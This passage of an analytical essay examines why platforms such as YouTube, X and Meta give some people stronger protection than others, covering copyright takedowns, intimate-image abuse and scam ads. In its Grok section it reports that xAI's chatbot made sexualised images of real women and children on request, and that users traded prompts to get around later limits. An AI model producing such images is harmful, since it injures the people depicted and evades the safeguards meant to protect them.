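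This is a good reason to check who makes automatic claims, since the victims of false ones are often small creators, but a weaker reason to exclude a small label with a clean record. Anyone can use the webform, including people who impersonate celebrities or want to remove a competitor's video, so its abuse rate is weak evidence about owners who have already sent valid requests. In the second half of 2023, the abuse rate for the Copyright Match Tool, which about three million channels could use, was 0.96%. That tool also shows that YouTube can help smaller owners find copies without letting them make automatic claims from reference files.

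Restricting access has not kept false claims out of Content ID either. For a study summarised in *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert privately uploaded several thousand videos. Content ID flagged 45% of those it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They blame the false flags on "copyright trolls" who claim rights they do not have. Content ID also protected major labels' music more effectively than independent labels'. Both error rates are for the music the researchers chose to upload and may not hold for YouTube as a whole.

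Bechtold and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to YouTube's rules on access. That supports the power account, though some small labels may have decided that joining was not worth the trouble. A small owner can also use Content ID through a service provider, usually for a fee or a share of the revenue. Even the largest owners do not get complete protection. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* reports that over 200,000 people had watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch* on YouTube around the time it reached cinemas.

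### Takedown on other platforms

Some platforms besides YouTube also do more than the DMCA requires. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield carried out three studies for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). In the first, they surveyed and interviewed more than three dozen platforms and copyright owners. In the second, they examined a random sample of automated removal requests, nearly all of them to remove pages from Google's search results. In the third, they examined requests to Google's image search, which came mostly from individuals and small businesses.

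About 4% of the automated requests targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and about 28% raised some question about their validity. Among image search requests, about 70% raised such questions, although one prolific sender accounted for much of this. Urban and colleagues explain that problems with automated requests mostly involved identifying the right work, while smaller owners more often had a doubtful claim to begin with. The doubtful claims from smaller owners give some support to YouTube's caution about them.

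A commentary on a University of Akron blog dismissed the report as overblown and its data as incomplete. The researchers did rely heavily on requests to Google, and they often had only the request to judge by, so a questionable request was not necessarily wrong. But automated requests have multiplied since then. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search received more than five billion in 2025, many of them for pages that were not in its index.

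The interviews are more useful for explaining voluntary safeguards. Many platforms still received few notices and had people read them. Others processed huge numbers automatically, and a few had adopted filters or other measures the law did not require, partly under pressure from large copyright owners. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (Sag, 2017) describes private "DMCA-plus" agreements between copyright owners and large platforms. A small owner has little to offer in such a negotiation and poses less of a threat.

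Goodyear (2025), in *Common Law Notice-and-Takedown*, found that several platforms, especially online shops, also give some trademark owners better removal tools than others. Some platforms require a registered trademark, even though owners of unregistered trademarks also have legal claims. This makes it less likely that unequal access is peculiar to YouTube or to music and film.

### Users whose lawful videos disappear

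The DMCA lets people object when a platform wrongly removes their work, but few do. In 2025, uploaders disputed about one in 200 Content ID claims, or 12.8 million, and won 67% of the disputes. Some of those who lost appealed, and 75% of the appeals succeeded.

YouTube considers disputes rare and the process a real remedy for those who need it. An uploader wins if the claimant withdraws or does not answer within 30 days, so a win does not prove that the claim was false. Undisputed claims may also be wrong. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that creators do not object because they fear losing their channels. If 1% of undisputed claims were wrong, there would be about 25 million mistakes in a year, nearly three times the number of disputes that uploaders won.

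For most uploaders the loss is small, perhaps a few dollars of advertising revenue or a home video without its music. Disputing the claim takes time and carries a risk, and a successful dispute doesn't help the next person the same claimant targets. Olson's problem applies here too, because copyright owners have trade associations and lawyers, while the people who lose lawful videos each have only a small stake. Users have a few organised advocates, including EFF and Public Knowledge, but they cannot threaten YouTube with a billion-dollar suit on users' behalf.

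### What a machine can match

Feasibility may partly explain why platforms filter copyright so thoroughly, even though many other harms are more serious. Software can compare a song with the original, but it has no reference file for a threat, a new fraud or a false rumour, so nobody could build a Content ID for those harms in the same way.

It does not explain why some owners get the better tool, because an independent musician's song is as easy to fingerprint as a major label's. Matching also cannot determine whether an uploader had a licence or was lawfully reviewing a film. Google admitted in 2007 that "no technology can tell legal from infringing material" without the owners' help. YouTube built the filter anyway and left the legal question to claims and disputes between owners and uploaders. YouTube says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its copyright tools, so this kind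 of enforcement is feasible partly because the company paid to develop it.

The same technique also protects people with almost no power: children shown in images of sexual abuse. These children cannot organise, and police have never identified many of them. Yet in 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which recognises known abuse images even after someone has resized or slightly altered them, and many large platforms adopted it. YouTube built a similar tool for video and lets other companies use it for free. The simplest version of the power account, in which companies protect only those who can hurt them, cannot explain this.

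The liability account explains this better, but not fully. Knowingly possessing or distributing such images is a serious federal crime, and Section 230 gives no protection from federal criminal law. Platforms must also report the images they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearinghouse that works with the police. But US law does not require them to search. A company that looks for the images takes on reporting duties it could have avoided, which suggests that the severity of the harm or the beliefs of its staff also influenced the decision.

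Power may still have helped indirectly. The children are what Mitchell, Agle and Wood call dependent stakeholders, but police, legislators, parents and advertisers all take their side. Matching also requires somebody to supply reference files. Copyright owners supply their own, while the clearinghouse and similar organisations keep lists of fingerprints for known abuse images. Matching cannot recognise a new abuse image until somebody has found it and added its fingerprint to a list.

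Adults whose intimate images are shared without their consent fall between these two groups. Once a victim has reported an image, a platform can check later uploads against it, so finding copies of that image is much the same technical problem as finding copies of a stolen song.

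## Intimate images on X and in Grok

According to figures that Li and colleagues cite, about one in eight American adults has had intimate images shared without their consent or been threatened with it, and roughly 90% of victims are women. Many suffer lasting distress, some face blackmail or lose work, and some have killed themselves. Few people would consider this less serious than copying a song. Yet until recently victims had few ways to make a platform act. Nearly every state has a law against sharing such images, but these laws mostly punish the person who posted the image, if the police can find them, while Section 230 protected the platform that kept it online.

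### Fifty reports to X

Li and colleagues wanted to see how X treats victims without using pictures of real people. They generated nude images of five invented women, all white and apparently in their twenties or thirties, and ran facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five images from each of ten new X accounts, using hashtags common on pornographic posts.

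The researchers then posed as the women and sent 50 separate reports, half through X's copyright form and half through its form for non-consensual nudity. The core of the two messages was almost the same. The sender wrote that she did not consent to the photo being posted and asked X to remove it immediately. In the copyright reports she also wrote that she owned the copyright to the photo, and in the nudity reports that it showed her.

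X removed the 25 images in the copyright group after about 20 hours on average, and the first ones after 13. It also temporarily suspended all five accounts that had posted them and emailed each a copy of the complaint. The 25 images in the nudity group were still online three weeks later. X did not reply to the reports, and it did not penalize or warn the five accounts that had posted these images. Yet X's policy, last updated in December 2021, explicitly covers sexual deepfakes and requires immediate, permanent suspension of the person who first posts one.

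The posts averaged only eight views each. The images that X removed had slightly fewer views than the ones it left up, so dealing with popular posts first, as a platform might reasonably do, can't explain the result.

### Why the form made such a difference

The same five women appeared in both groups, so X was not favouring one kind of victim over another. X acted within a day when an invented student with no money, fame or followers complained under copyright law, but did nothing when she complained under X's own rules. This is good evidence for the liability account, and it also shows that a legal right can give power to someone who otherwise has none.

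The two forms differed in other ways, though. The copyright form required a postal address, a link to the original image and a legal declaration, so X received a more complete claim and had less to decide. The copyright message was also longer. A short one had failed in a trial run, and X had asked for more information. Only the nudity form required official identification, and because the women were invented, a strict identity check could have counted against those reports. But X did not ask for more information about them. If it had taken the reports seriously but doubted them, it presumably would have asked.

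X probably acted on 25 invalid copyright claims, because US law generally gives no copyright in an image that a machine produces from a prompt. X may not have known that the images were AI-made, but it accepted the claims easily, which suggests that it was not checking them very carefully.

Consent is harder to judge than copying, particularly on a site that allows consensual pornography. That could explain slow or inconsistent decisions, but it is a poor explanation for why X failed in all 25 cases, when each time a woman who said she was the person pictured had told X that she did not consent.

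For practical reasons, the researchers sent the copyright reports a week after the nudity reports. X might have changed its staffing or rules in between, but the images reported for nudity were still online, with their reports pending, while X was removing the ones reported for copyright.

X removed all the images of each woman in the copyright group within minutes of one another, so it may have made one decision per woman rather than one per image. The study would then contain only ten decisions. Even so, if the choice of form had made no difference, the chance that all five removals would fall in the copyright group would be only 1 in 252.

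The audit can't establish how other platforms behave, or how X treats men, older women and women who are not white. Qiwei Li, the lead author, told UMSI, the university's information school, that "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies." The experiment supports this for X in 2024. Li's further remark that platform goodwill doesn't work would need evidence from more than one platform.

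Copyright is also a bad remedy for most real victims. It normally belongs to whoever took the photo, so it may help a woman whose former partner posts her selfie but not one whose partner took the picture. X also passes the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the image, who may be the person she is afraid of. In the researchers' trial runs, a successful copyright report against one post left identical copies online, even on the same account, although matching software could have caught them.

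### The Take It Down Act

Copyright owners got a legal procedure for removing material from platforms in 1998, 28 years before victims of intimate image abuse did. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) traces American laws against this abuse to the early 2010s, when states began passing them in response to "revenge porn" websites. Congress considered federal bills in 2023 and 2024 but passed neither.

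The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025, with support from both parties and from the First Lady, Melania Trump. It made publishing such images a federal crime. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to offer a clear way to request removal, take down an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and remove any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties. According to the FTC (2026), each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

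This raised the cost of ignoring a victim, while the harm to the victim stayed the same as before the Act. If the FTC counted every image as one violation, ignoring 25 images, as X did in 2024, would now expose it to about $1.3 million in penalties. Suppose a platform spends $10 to have somebody read a report (an invented figure). Reading reports is then worthwhile if the FTC penalizes the platform for even one in every 5,300 valid reports it ignores.

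But victims have this power only through the FTC, which chooses the platforms to pursue. They are therefore still dependent stakeholders, though with a stronger ally. They also do most of the work of getting images removed. As Li told UMSI, survivors must still search for the images, document them, report them and start again when the images reappear on another site.

The FTC began by sending letters. In the week before the deadline, its chairman reminded major platforms, including Alphabet, Meta and Reddit, of their duties. On 20 May, the FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which undress people in photos. Advocates for victims told *Axios* that week that strong implementation would require taking companies to court. In September, the FTC was asking the public, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, to report platforms that missed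 the 48-hour deadline.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, expects the FTC to enforce the Act unevenly. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, might face few consequences whatever they do, while platforms with less political protection hurry to look compliant. If so, the company's power would matter as much as the victim's.

Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline and found some way to report AI-made intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added a menu option that names the Act. Some of the other forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's appeared to be available only to people with an account. This shows that companies responded to the deadline, but it is weak evidence that they remove the images, since X also had a form in 2024. Repeating the Michigan audit would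 be a much better test of removal.

### When platforms remove too much

The Act gives platforms a strong reason to remove an image and little reason to check whether removal is justified, a result Pfefferkorn calls "shoot first, ask questions never." A platform risks a large penalty if it ignores a valid request, but as the law firm Proskauer explains, it is protected if it removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

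The DMCA creates a similar imbalance but at least lets uploaders send a counter-notice, while the Take It Down Act has no such provision. Pfefferkorn worries that people might use false reports against sex workers' consensual images, against transgender people and against political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too."

These objections are serious, but they don't show that the old arrangement was better. In the audit, X wrongly left images up in all 25 cases. The people likely to suffer from wrongful removals are also mostly a diffuse group with little power, so the Act may protect one weak group while doing some harm to another. A counter-notice would help people whose content was wrongly removed, but it would also force some victims to argue with their abusers while the image stayed online or came back.

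### Grok and the undressing images

The Take It Down Act deals with images after somebody has posted them. A company that runs an image generator can stop them earlier by refusing to make them. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, so his companies could act at either point.

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools for making and editing images, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it in a few words to undress them, and Grok would post the result on X. Some of the people in the images were children. Musk at first joined in, asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini and calling the result "perfect," according to Masnick (2026) on the technology blog Techdirt. After journalists reported that users were making such images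 of children, Musk wrote that people who did this would "suffer consequences."

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children, a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Vergnolle describes all of these as child sexual abuse material, but the legal definition differs between countries. Australia's online safety regulator said in January that the possible child abuse images it had reviewed so far did not meet its legal threshold. The dispute affects how many of the images were criminal, but it does little to weaken the judgement that the harm was large, especially as most of Grok's sexualised images showed adult women and are not included in the 23,000.

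Governments reacted within days. The dates below come from Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*.

| January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | Paris prosecutors say they will investigate |
| 3 | Reuters reports a "flood" of nearly nude images; India demands a report from X on what it is doing to comply with the law |
| 5 | Ofcom, the British regulator, demands an explanation |
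| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 | Three US senators ask Apple and Google to enforce their app-store rules |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation, which could end in a fine or a ban |
| 14 | California's governor calls on the state's attorney general to investigate; X announces new limits on Grok |

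The first restriction during this backlash allowed only paying users to make or edit images. Virginia's attorney general later argued that this "simply made that generation profitable." Payment records make users easier to trace, which may have deterred some of them, and fewer users presumably meant fewer images. But an image that undresses a woman harms her just as much when a subscriber makes it, so a company mainly concerned with the harm would hardly have stopped at this restriction.

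On 14 January, X went further and announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also said that it would stop users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. This second limit closely fits the liability account, since a fake picture hurts a woman just as much if she lives somewhere without a law against it, and people anywhere can look at it. The paper mills that Gray and Shadbegian studied similarly polluted more near a state border, because the people on the other side had less influence over them.

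These limits were more voluntary in some countries than in others. Britain and the European Union already required platforms to deal with illegal content, so X was partly complying with the law there. In the United States, the platform duties of the Take It Down Act were still four months away, and the Act, which applies to nudity and sexual acts, probably does not cover bikini pictures. The worldwide limit on editing therefore went beyond what American law specifically required, although X adopted it under threat from several governments.

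### Investigations and lawsuits since January

Despite the limits, users could still make sexualised images of real people through Grok's separate app and website, according to Virginia's lawsuit, and they openly traded prompts for getting around the restrictions. In June the Canadian privacy commissioner found that Grok had broken privacy law (Mullick, 2026, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*). The same week, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit images still on the platform.

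In July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). The company also sued Minnesota over a new state law that bars developers and websites from letting users create a realistic image that shows an identifiable person's intimate body part when the original photo did not show it. Each violation can bring a $500,000 penalty, more than nine times the penalty under the Take It Down Act.

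xAI argued that the law restricts free speech. It filed its complaint on 27 July, five days before the law took effect and almost three months after the governor had signed it. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that follows the case, reports that a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited so long and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

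xAI told the appeals court that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people, even as it fought a law against the practice. One explanation is that firms restrain themselves partly to avoid stricter laws, as Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found. Voluntary limits burden a company less than a law does, because it can loosen them later and pays no fine when they fail.

The lawsuit also has less cynical explanations. A filter that blocked 99.99% of a million attempts would still let 100 images through, and at the maximum penalty those would cost xAI $50 million. Even a developer that wanted to stop the images might object to that. Masnick, who thinks people should shun both Grok and nudify apps, considers the Minnesota law far too broad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional." The lawsuit is therefore weak evidence about xAI's motives in January.

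Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. Its attorney general alleges that xAI removed industry-standard safeguards so that Grok could catch up with its competitors, and that X misled the public in January about its new limits. SpaceX now owns xAI and has renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. The company replied that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. No court has yet ruled on Virginia's allegations.

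The European Commission was still investigating X at the beginning of December, when an EU ban on nudification tools took effect. Developers who sell in the EU must now refuse requests to undress people in images, which had been a voluntary safeguard.

### What X knew before it acted

X tightened its rules 11 days after the Reuters report, when two countries had already imposed blocks and a British ban was possible. That timing favours the power and liability accounts, unless the company first learned of the harm from the same reports that brought in the regulators. This is hard to believe, because Grok was posting the images publicly on the company's own site and the company's owner had joined in the trend.

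X may have misjudged the risk beforehand. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, even though X had built it into the site. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." But Musk's companies can't easily blame their conduct on ignorance, because they did so little to learn about the danger, like DuPont when it put off studying PFOA. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

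The power account does not easily explain how X treated famous victims. The people whom users undressed in images included famous actresses and the First Lady, who had championed the Take It Down Act only months earlier. X left them as unprotected as private citizens, and its limit on editing covered everyone. If influence were enough, X should have protected these women first, perhaps by blocking their names, and left everybody else exposed. Fame seems to have given the victims little direct influence over Musk's companies. Governments had more because they could block the product, and they were responding largely to the abuse of women and children who were not well known. The size of the harm therefore probably did influence X indirectly, by making governments willing to use their power.

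### Developers that already refused

Grok's competitors are the best evidence against the power account. Virginia alleges that most major AI developers had designed their products to prevent users from making any sexualised images, in order to prevent non-consensual ones. OpenAI had already removed the most explicit pictures from the training data of its image generator DALL·E 2 when it introduced the tool in April 2022, and had taken steps to stop it from generating realistic faces of real people. That was three years before the Take It Down Act and well before any country blocked an AI tool over such images. The women these limits protected had not organised or sued, and most did not know they were at risk.

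Virginia has an interest in making other AI developers look good because its case depends on contrasting them with xAI. But xAI drew the same contrast in its own marketing, promising that Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems." It later sold a "spicy mode" for its video generator.

A product may still make such images even if its developer has a rule against them. X had a clear policy against non-consensual nudity in 2024, but it did not help the women in the audit. To compare developers properly, researchers would have to send the same photos and requests to each generator and count the refusals. The requests would have to include milder ones, such as showing the person in a bikini, which a nudity filter may miss.

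If the rivals' limits do mostly work, the liability and feasibility accounts do not easily explain the difference from Grok. The companies sold similar products in the same country under the same laws, and if the others could block these images, xAI could have too. The beliefs of the people in charge are a better explanation. Musk had argued for fewer restrictions on speech long before Grok could edit photos, and xAI instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. These beliefs were on record beforehand, but it is less clear that acting on them put the company at a disadvantage. xAI's permissiveness has led to blocks and lawsuits, but the company also expected edgy content to attract users, so its beliefs and its commercial interests both favored loose limits.

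The same doubt applies to the developers that refused. They may have cared about the women in the photos. They may also have expected to lose business customers, investors or their place in the app stores after a scandal, in which case they were responding to stakeholder power before anyone used it. A company that advertises its chatbot as spicy has less to lose from such a scandal than one that sells software to schools and banks.

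Refusing all sexual images is also easier than what xAI tried to do. If a company's generator makes no nudes, the company never has to work out whether the person in a photo is real or has agreed. Once it allows some sexual content, as X and xAI both did, it has to make those distinctions millions of times, and some of its mistakes will hurt people. Feasibility therefore helps explain why Grok's later limits let some prohibited images through, but xAI created much of the difficulty by choosing to sell content that its competitors refused to offer.

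## Meta: which users, countries and advertisers faced enforcement

Outsiders rarely see how a company decides whom to protect, so they can only infer why xAI or its competitors acted as they did. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and was called Facebook until October 2021, is easier to study because journalists have obtained many of its internal documents.

### Cross-check

Meta normally removes a post soon after its software or a reviewer decides that the post breaks the rules. In 2013, under the programme now called cross-check, it began keeping lists of users whose posts would get further human review before Meta took any action. Until September 2020, most employees could add a name. In October 2021 the lists covered about 660,000 users, pages and other "entities", according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The lists included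 politicians, journalists, celebrities and human rights defenders, as well as valuable advertisers, whom Meta added "to protect revenue."

Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed documents about the programme in 2021. Meta then asked for advice from the Oversight Board, a body it had created to review its moderation decisions. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, reports that a listed user's post could go through as many as five reviews, the last by Meta's global leadership, and stayed up if any one reviewer found it acceptable. Everyone could see and share the post during the reviews. A decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days.

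The Brazilian footballer Neymar, whose posts had this protection, shared intimate images of another person without consent, the same kind of harm that X ignored in the Michigan audit. The video got 56 million views before Meta removed it more than a day later, a delay Meta blamed on a backlog. The normal penalty was to disable the account, but Meta only removed the post. It later announced a deal for Neymar to stream games on Facebook.

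Meta had a serious reason for extra review, because it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day and even 99% accuracy would have meant a million daily mistakes. *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (Clegg, 2021) gives activists who draw attention to violence and journalists who report from conflict zones as cases for extra review. A wrongful removal also affects more people if the account has millions of followers. On this reasoning, Meta gave extra protection where its mistakes would do the most harm, as the harm account predicts.

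The lists did not follow that reasoning very closely. Meta had a team to enrol every eligible government official and a spending threshold for businesses, but it had no comprehensive way to identify journalists or human rights defenders. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with the fallout from a mistake, and it gave its "extremely high severity" tag to users whose complaints might reach the chief executive. That is almost a direct measure of stakeholder power. The board concluded that cross-check appeared "more directly structured and calibrated to satisfy business concerns" than to protect vulnerable voices. Meta would not show the board the list, so the board judged mostly from Meta's criteria and some aggregate data.

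According to those data, the United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but produced 42% of the posts that went through the reviews for listed users. This was about seven times as many posts per user as in the rest of the world. Meta also earned about 12 times as much per person in the United States and Canada as in Asia-Pacific. North American celebrities have followers everywhere, which might justify part of the gap in reviews, but wrongful removals are unlikely to have been seven times as harmful in North America as elsewhere.

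In 2021 Meta added a second kind of cross-check, in which an algorithm picks out posts by any user that Meta may have misjudged at first. Reviewers found that 70% to 80% of the posts they checked this way did not break the rules. But they had to review listed users' posts first, and if nobody had reached an ordinary user's post after two to four days, Meta removed it. Listed users' posts stayed up if nobody had time to review them.

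Meta accepted 11 of the board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part. It promised to clear the backlog and, where possible, to separate users listed for business reasons from those listed for human rights reasons. It said it already removed some extremely serious material while a review was pending. But it refused to mark protected politicians and businesses publicly, arguing that this would make them targets. The board thought public criticism had prompted at least some of the earlier changes to cross-check. Haugen's disclosures had given ordinary users some power that they lacked while the programme was little known.

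### Countries and languages

Haugen's documents also show that Facebook directed most of its work against misinformation to the United States. The US share was 84% in 2020, according to an internal summary described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). The NZ Herald reported that 87% of the budget for developing software to detect misinformation went to the United States. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021), citing *The Atlantic*, gave 87% as the US share of staff hours and noted that 90% of users lived outside the country. The reports disagree about what Facebook was measuring, but by any of these figures it devoted roughly 47 to 60 times as much to each American user as to each user elsewhere.

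These figures somewhat overstate the difference in protection, because software developed for American English also works on English posts in other countries, and 2020 was a presidential election year in the United States. They cover only misinformation, so they do not show how Facebook divided its work on threats or child abuse.

Facebook also ranked countries in tiers. The United States, Brazil and India were in "tier zero", which received the most resources and continuous oversight, and about 30 countries got some additional help, according to Business Insider. India's place in the top tier is evidence that revenue wasn't the only factor, because its many users each bring in little money. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Indian users still lacked important protections common in English-speaking countries. A test account that imitated a user in southern India and followed all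 of Facebook's recommendations soon had a feed full of nationalist propaganda, misinformation and gore, The Logic reported.

Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country in 2017. UN investigators later criticised Facebook's role in spreading hatred against them, and the company admitted in 2018 that it had been too slow to act. In 2020 it placed Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the countries at highest risk, yet it had no misinformation classifier (software that flags probable falsehoods) for any of them, according to Platformer's *The tier list*. It also had no hate-speech classifier for Ethiopia during a civil war that, by some estimates, killed hundreds of thousands of people. The researcher Berhan Taye said Facebook failed to take down much of the material that she and a team of volunteers had reported.

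Nobody knows how many lives better moderation would have saved. But Facebook's own risk ratings show that it expected a great deal of harm in these countries, which counts against the view that safeguards follow the size of the harm.

Feasibility explains part of the neglect. If a classifier costs $2 million to build (an invented figure), it costs one cent per user in a country with 200 million users and 40 cents in one with 5 million. A company that wanted to protect as many people as possible on a fixed budget would neglect languages with few users, at least until violence where they are spoken became much more severe. But translating a reporting form costs very little. Facebook had about 5 million users in Afghanistan. According to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*, in January 2021, months before the Taliban took over, it had translated only a few of its hate speech reporting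 categories into Pashto.

Facebook replied that it had native speakers reviewing content in more than 70 languages and had hired more people with expertise in particular countries. Miranda Sissons, its director of human rights policy, told Platformer that the way the company allocated resources reflected best practices suggested by the United Nations. But under the UN's guiding principles for business, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, and by that standard Ethiopia should have been among the first priorities.

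Language coverage was still incomplete after these disclosures. Meta told the Oversight Board that, for some languages, reviewers who were not native speakers relied on translation software and a tool that highlights slurs. In 2023 Meta promised to find reviewers who spoke the language for all cross-check decisions "wherever possible", but warned that it would sometimes still need translation.

### Scam advertisements

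Newer documents compare the costs of protecting users and failing to protect them. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints Reuters' late-2025 investigations based on these documents. In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected one. By another internal estimate, Meta earned $7 billion a year just from ads with clear signs of fraud, which it showed to users 15 billion times a day.

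Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. To see how demanding this is, let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, *H* the cost of leaving a fraudster alone and *W* the cost of banning an honest business. A ban is worthwhile if

*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *W*

Meta could ban suspected fraudsters, leave them alone or charge them more for ads. Without the third option, a 95% threshold for bans would make sense only if wrongly banning an honest business were 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster continue. Stone said that tests of the higher prices showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. But Meta was also making money from advertisers it considered probable criminals. Although banning an advertiser is harsher than deleting a post, Meta's treatment of these advertisers looks generous compared with its readiness to remove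 ordinary users' posts that nobody had time to check.

Large advertisers had even more protection. Meta blocked a small advertiser after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without losing access. Search Engine Land's *Meta gave special content moderation treatment to top advertisers* reports that in 2023 Meta also sent flagged ads from customers spending over $1,500 a day to human reviewers instead of letting software penalize them. According to GRIP's *Meta defends using “guardrails” to protect its high spending advertisers*, Meta says that this prevented mistakes and did not give big spenders free rein.

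Meta also did more to protect the people whom fraudsters impersonated than the people they robbed. In 2022 it rated scam ads "low severity" and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands, because impersonation might upset public figures and advertisers. Blocking fake celebrities also protects fans who would have sent them money, but the documents give Meta's relationship with the celebrities as the reason. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports of fraudulent messages a week and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

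### What Meta expected regulators to cost

| Item | Meta's internal estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue from scam ads with higher legal risk | $7 billion a year |
| Penalties it expected for scam ads | Up to $1 billion |
| Cost of verifying every advertiser's identity | About $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue |
| Cost if Europe and Britain made it liable for users' losses | Up to $9.3 billion |

According to a Meta document from November 2024, the riskier scam ads brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than "the cost of any regulatory settlement." Meta's staff wrote this comparison down, whereas Shapira and Zingales had to reconstruct a similar one for DuPont from old memos and interest rates. The document also said that leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily doing more to vet advertisers. Stone denied that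 it was company policy to act only when compelled.

The expected costs explain why. In 2024, 4.8% of Meta's revenue was $7.9 billion, so verifying every advertiser might have cost almost $10 billion in the first year, many times the penalties Meta expected. Liability for users' losses in Europe and Britain would have cost about as much as verification, although verification alone would not have prevented all those losses. Feasibility can't explain the difference between Meta and Google. Meta believed it could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks, and Google voluntarily began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and says it has now covered more than 90% of them.

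In October 2024 executives proposed to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company focus on countries where it feared imminent regulatory action. The threat of such action worked in Taiwan, where regulators said they would fine Meta $180,000 for each scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta earned about $342 million a year there from ads that broke its rules on fraud and banned products, so 1,900 fines would have cancelled out a year's earnings from those ads. Staff calculated that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying, and Meta hurried to verify its advertisers.

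The law required verification in Taiwan. Meta was free to protect people elsewhere too, but its system showed the ads blocked there more often in other countries. Staff noted that "this would go for harm as well." In November 2025, Horwitz bought ads promising a return of 10% a week. Meta's system blocked him from targeting Taiwan or Singapore, which require verification, but more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil saw the ads.

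In Japan, where Meta feared a similar law, staff repeatedly ran the searches they thought regulators were using to find scam ads and deleted what they found. This removed real scams, but the staff's stated purpose was to make such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Japan did not impose the law, and Meta then used the same method in other countries. Stone said the practice is not misleading because deleting these ads also removes them from Meta's platforms.

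Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers shows that it could reduce fraud when it tried. Facebook is blocked in China, but Chinese companies bought over $18 billion of ads in 2024 to reach people abroad. Ads for scams, gambling and other banned content made up 19% of this revenue. A special team cut the share to 9% in half a year. Then, after what a document calls "follow-up from Zuck", Meta told the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back up to 16%. A consultant hired by Meta found that the Chinese government generally did not interfere when the victims were foreigners. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its disbanding but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

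The documents prove that Meta explicitly weighed penalties and lost revenue when it decided how hard to fight fraud, but harm may also have influenced its decisions. Meta created the China team after staff warned of growing harm, and it planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027. According to Stone, users' reports of scam ads fell by 58% in 18 months, and Meta removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. Stone also called the documents a selective view, which any leak is likely to be. Regulators also tend to act where fraud is common, so a company that followed them would often protect the people who most needed it.

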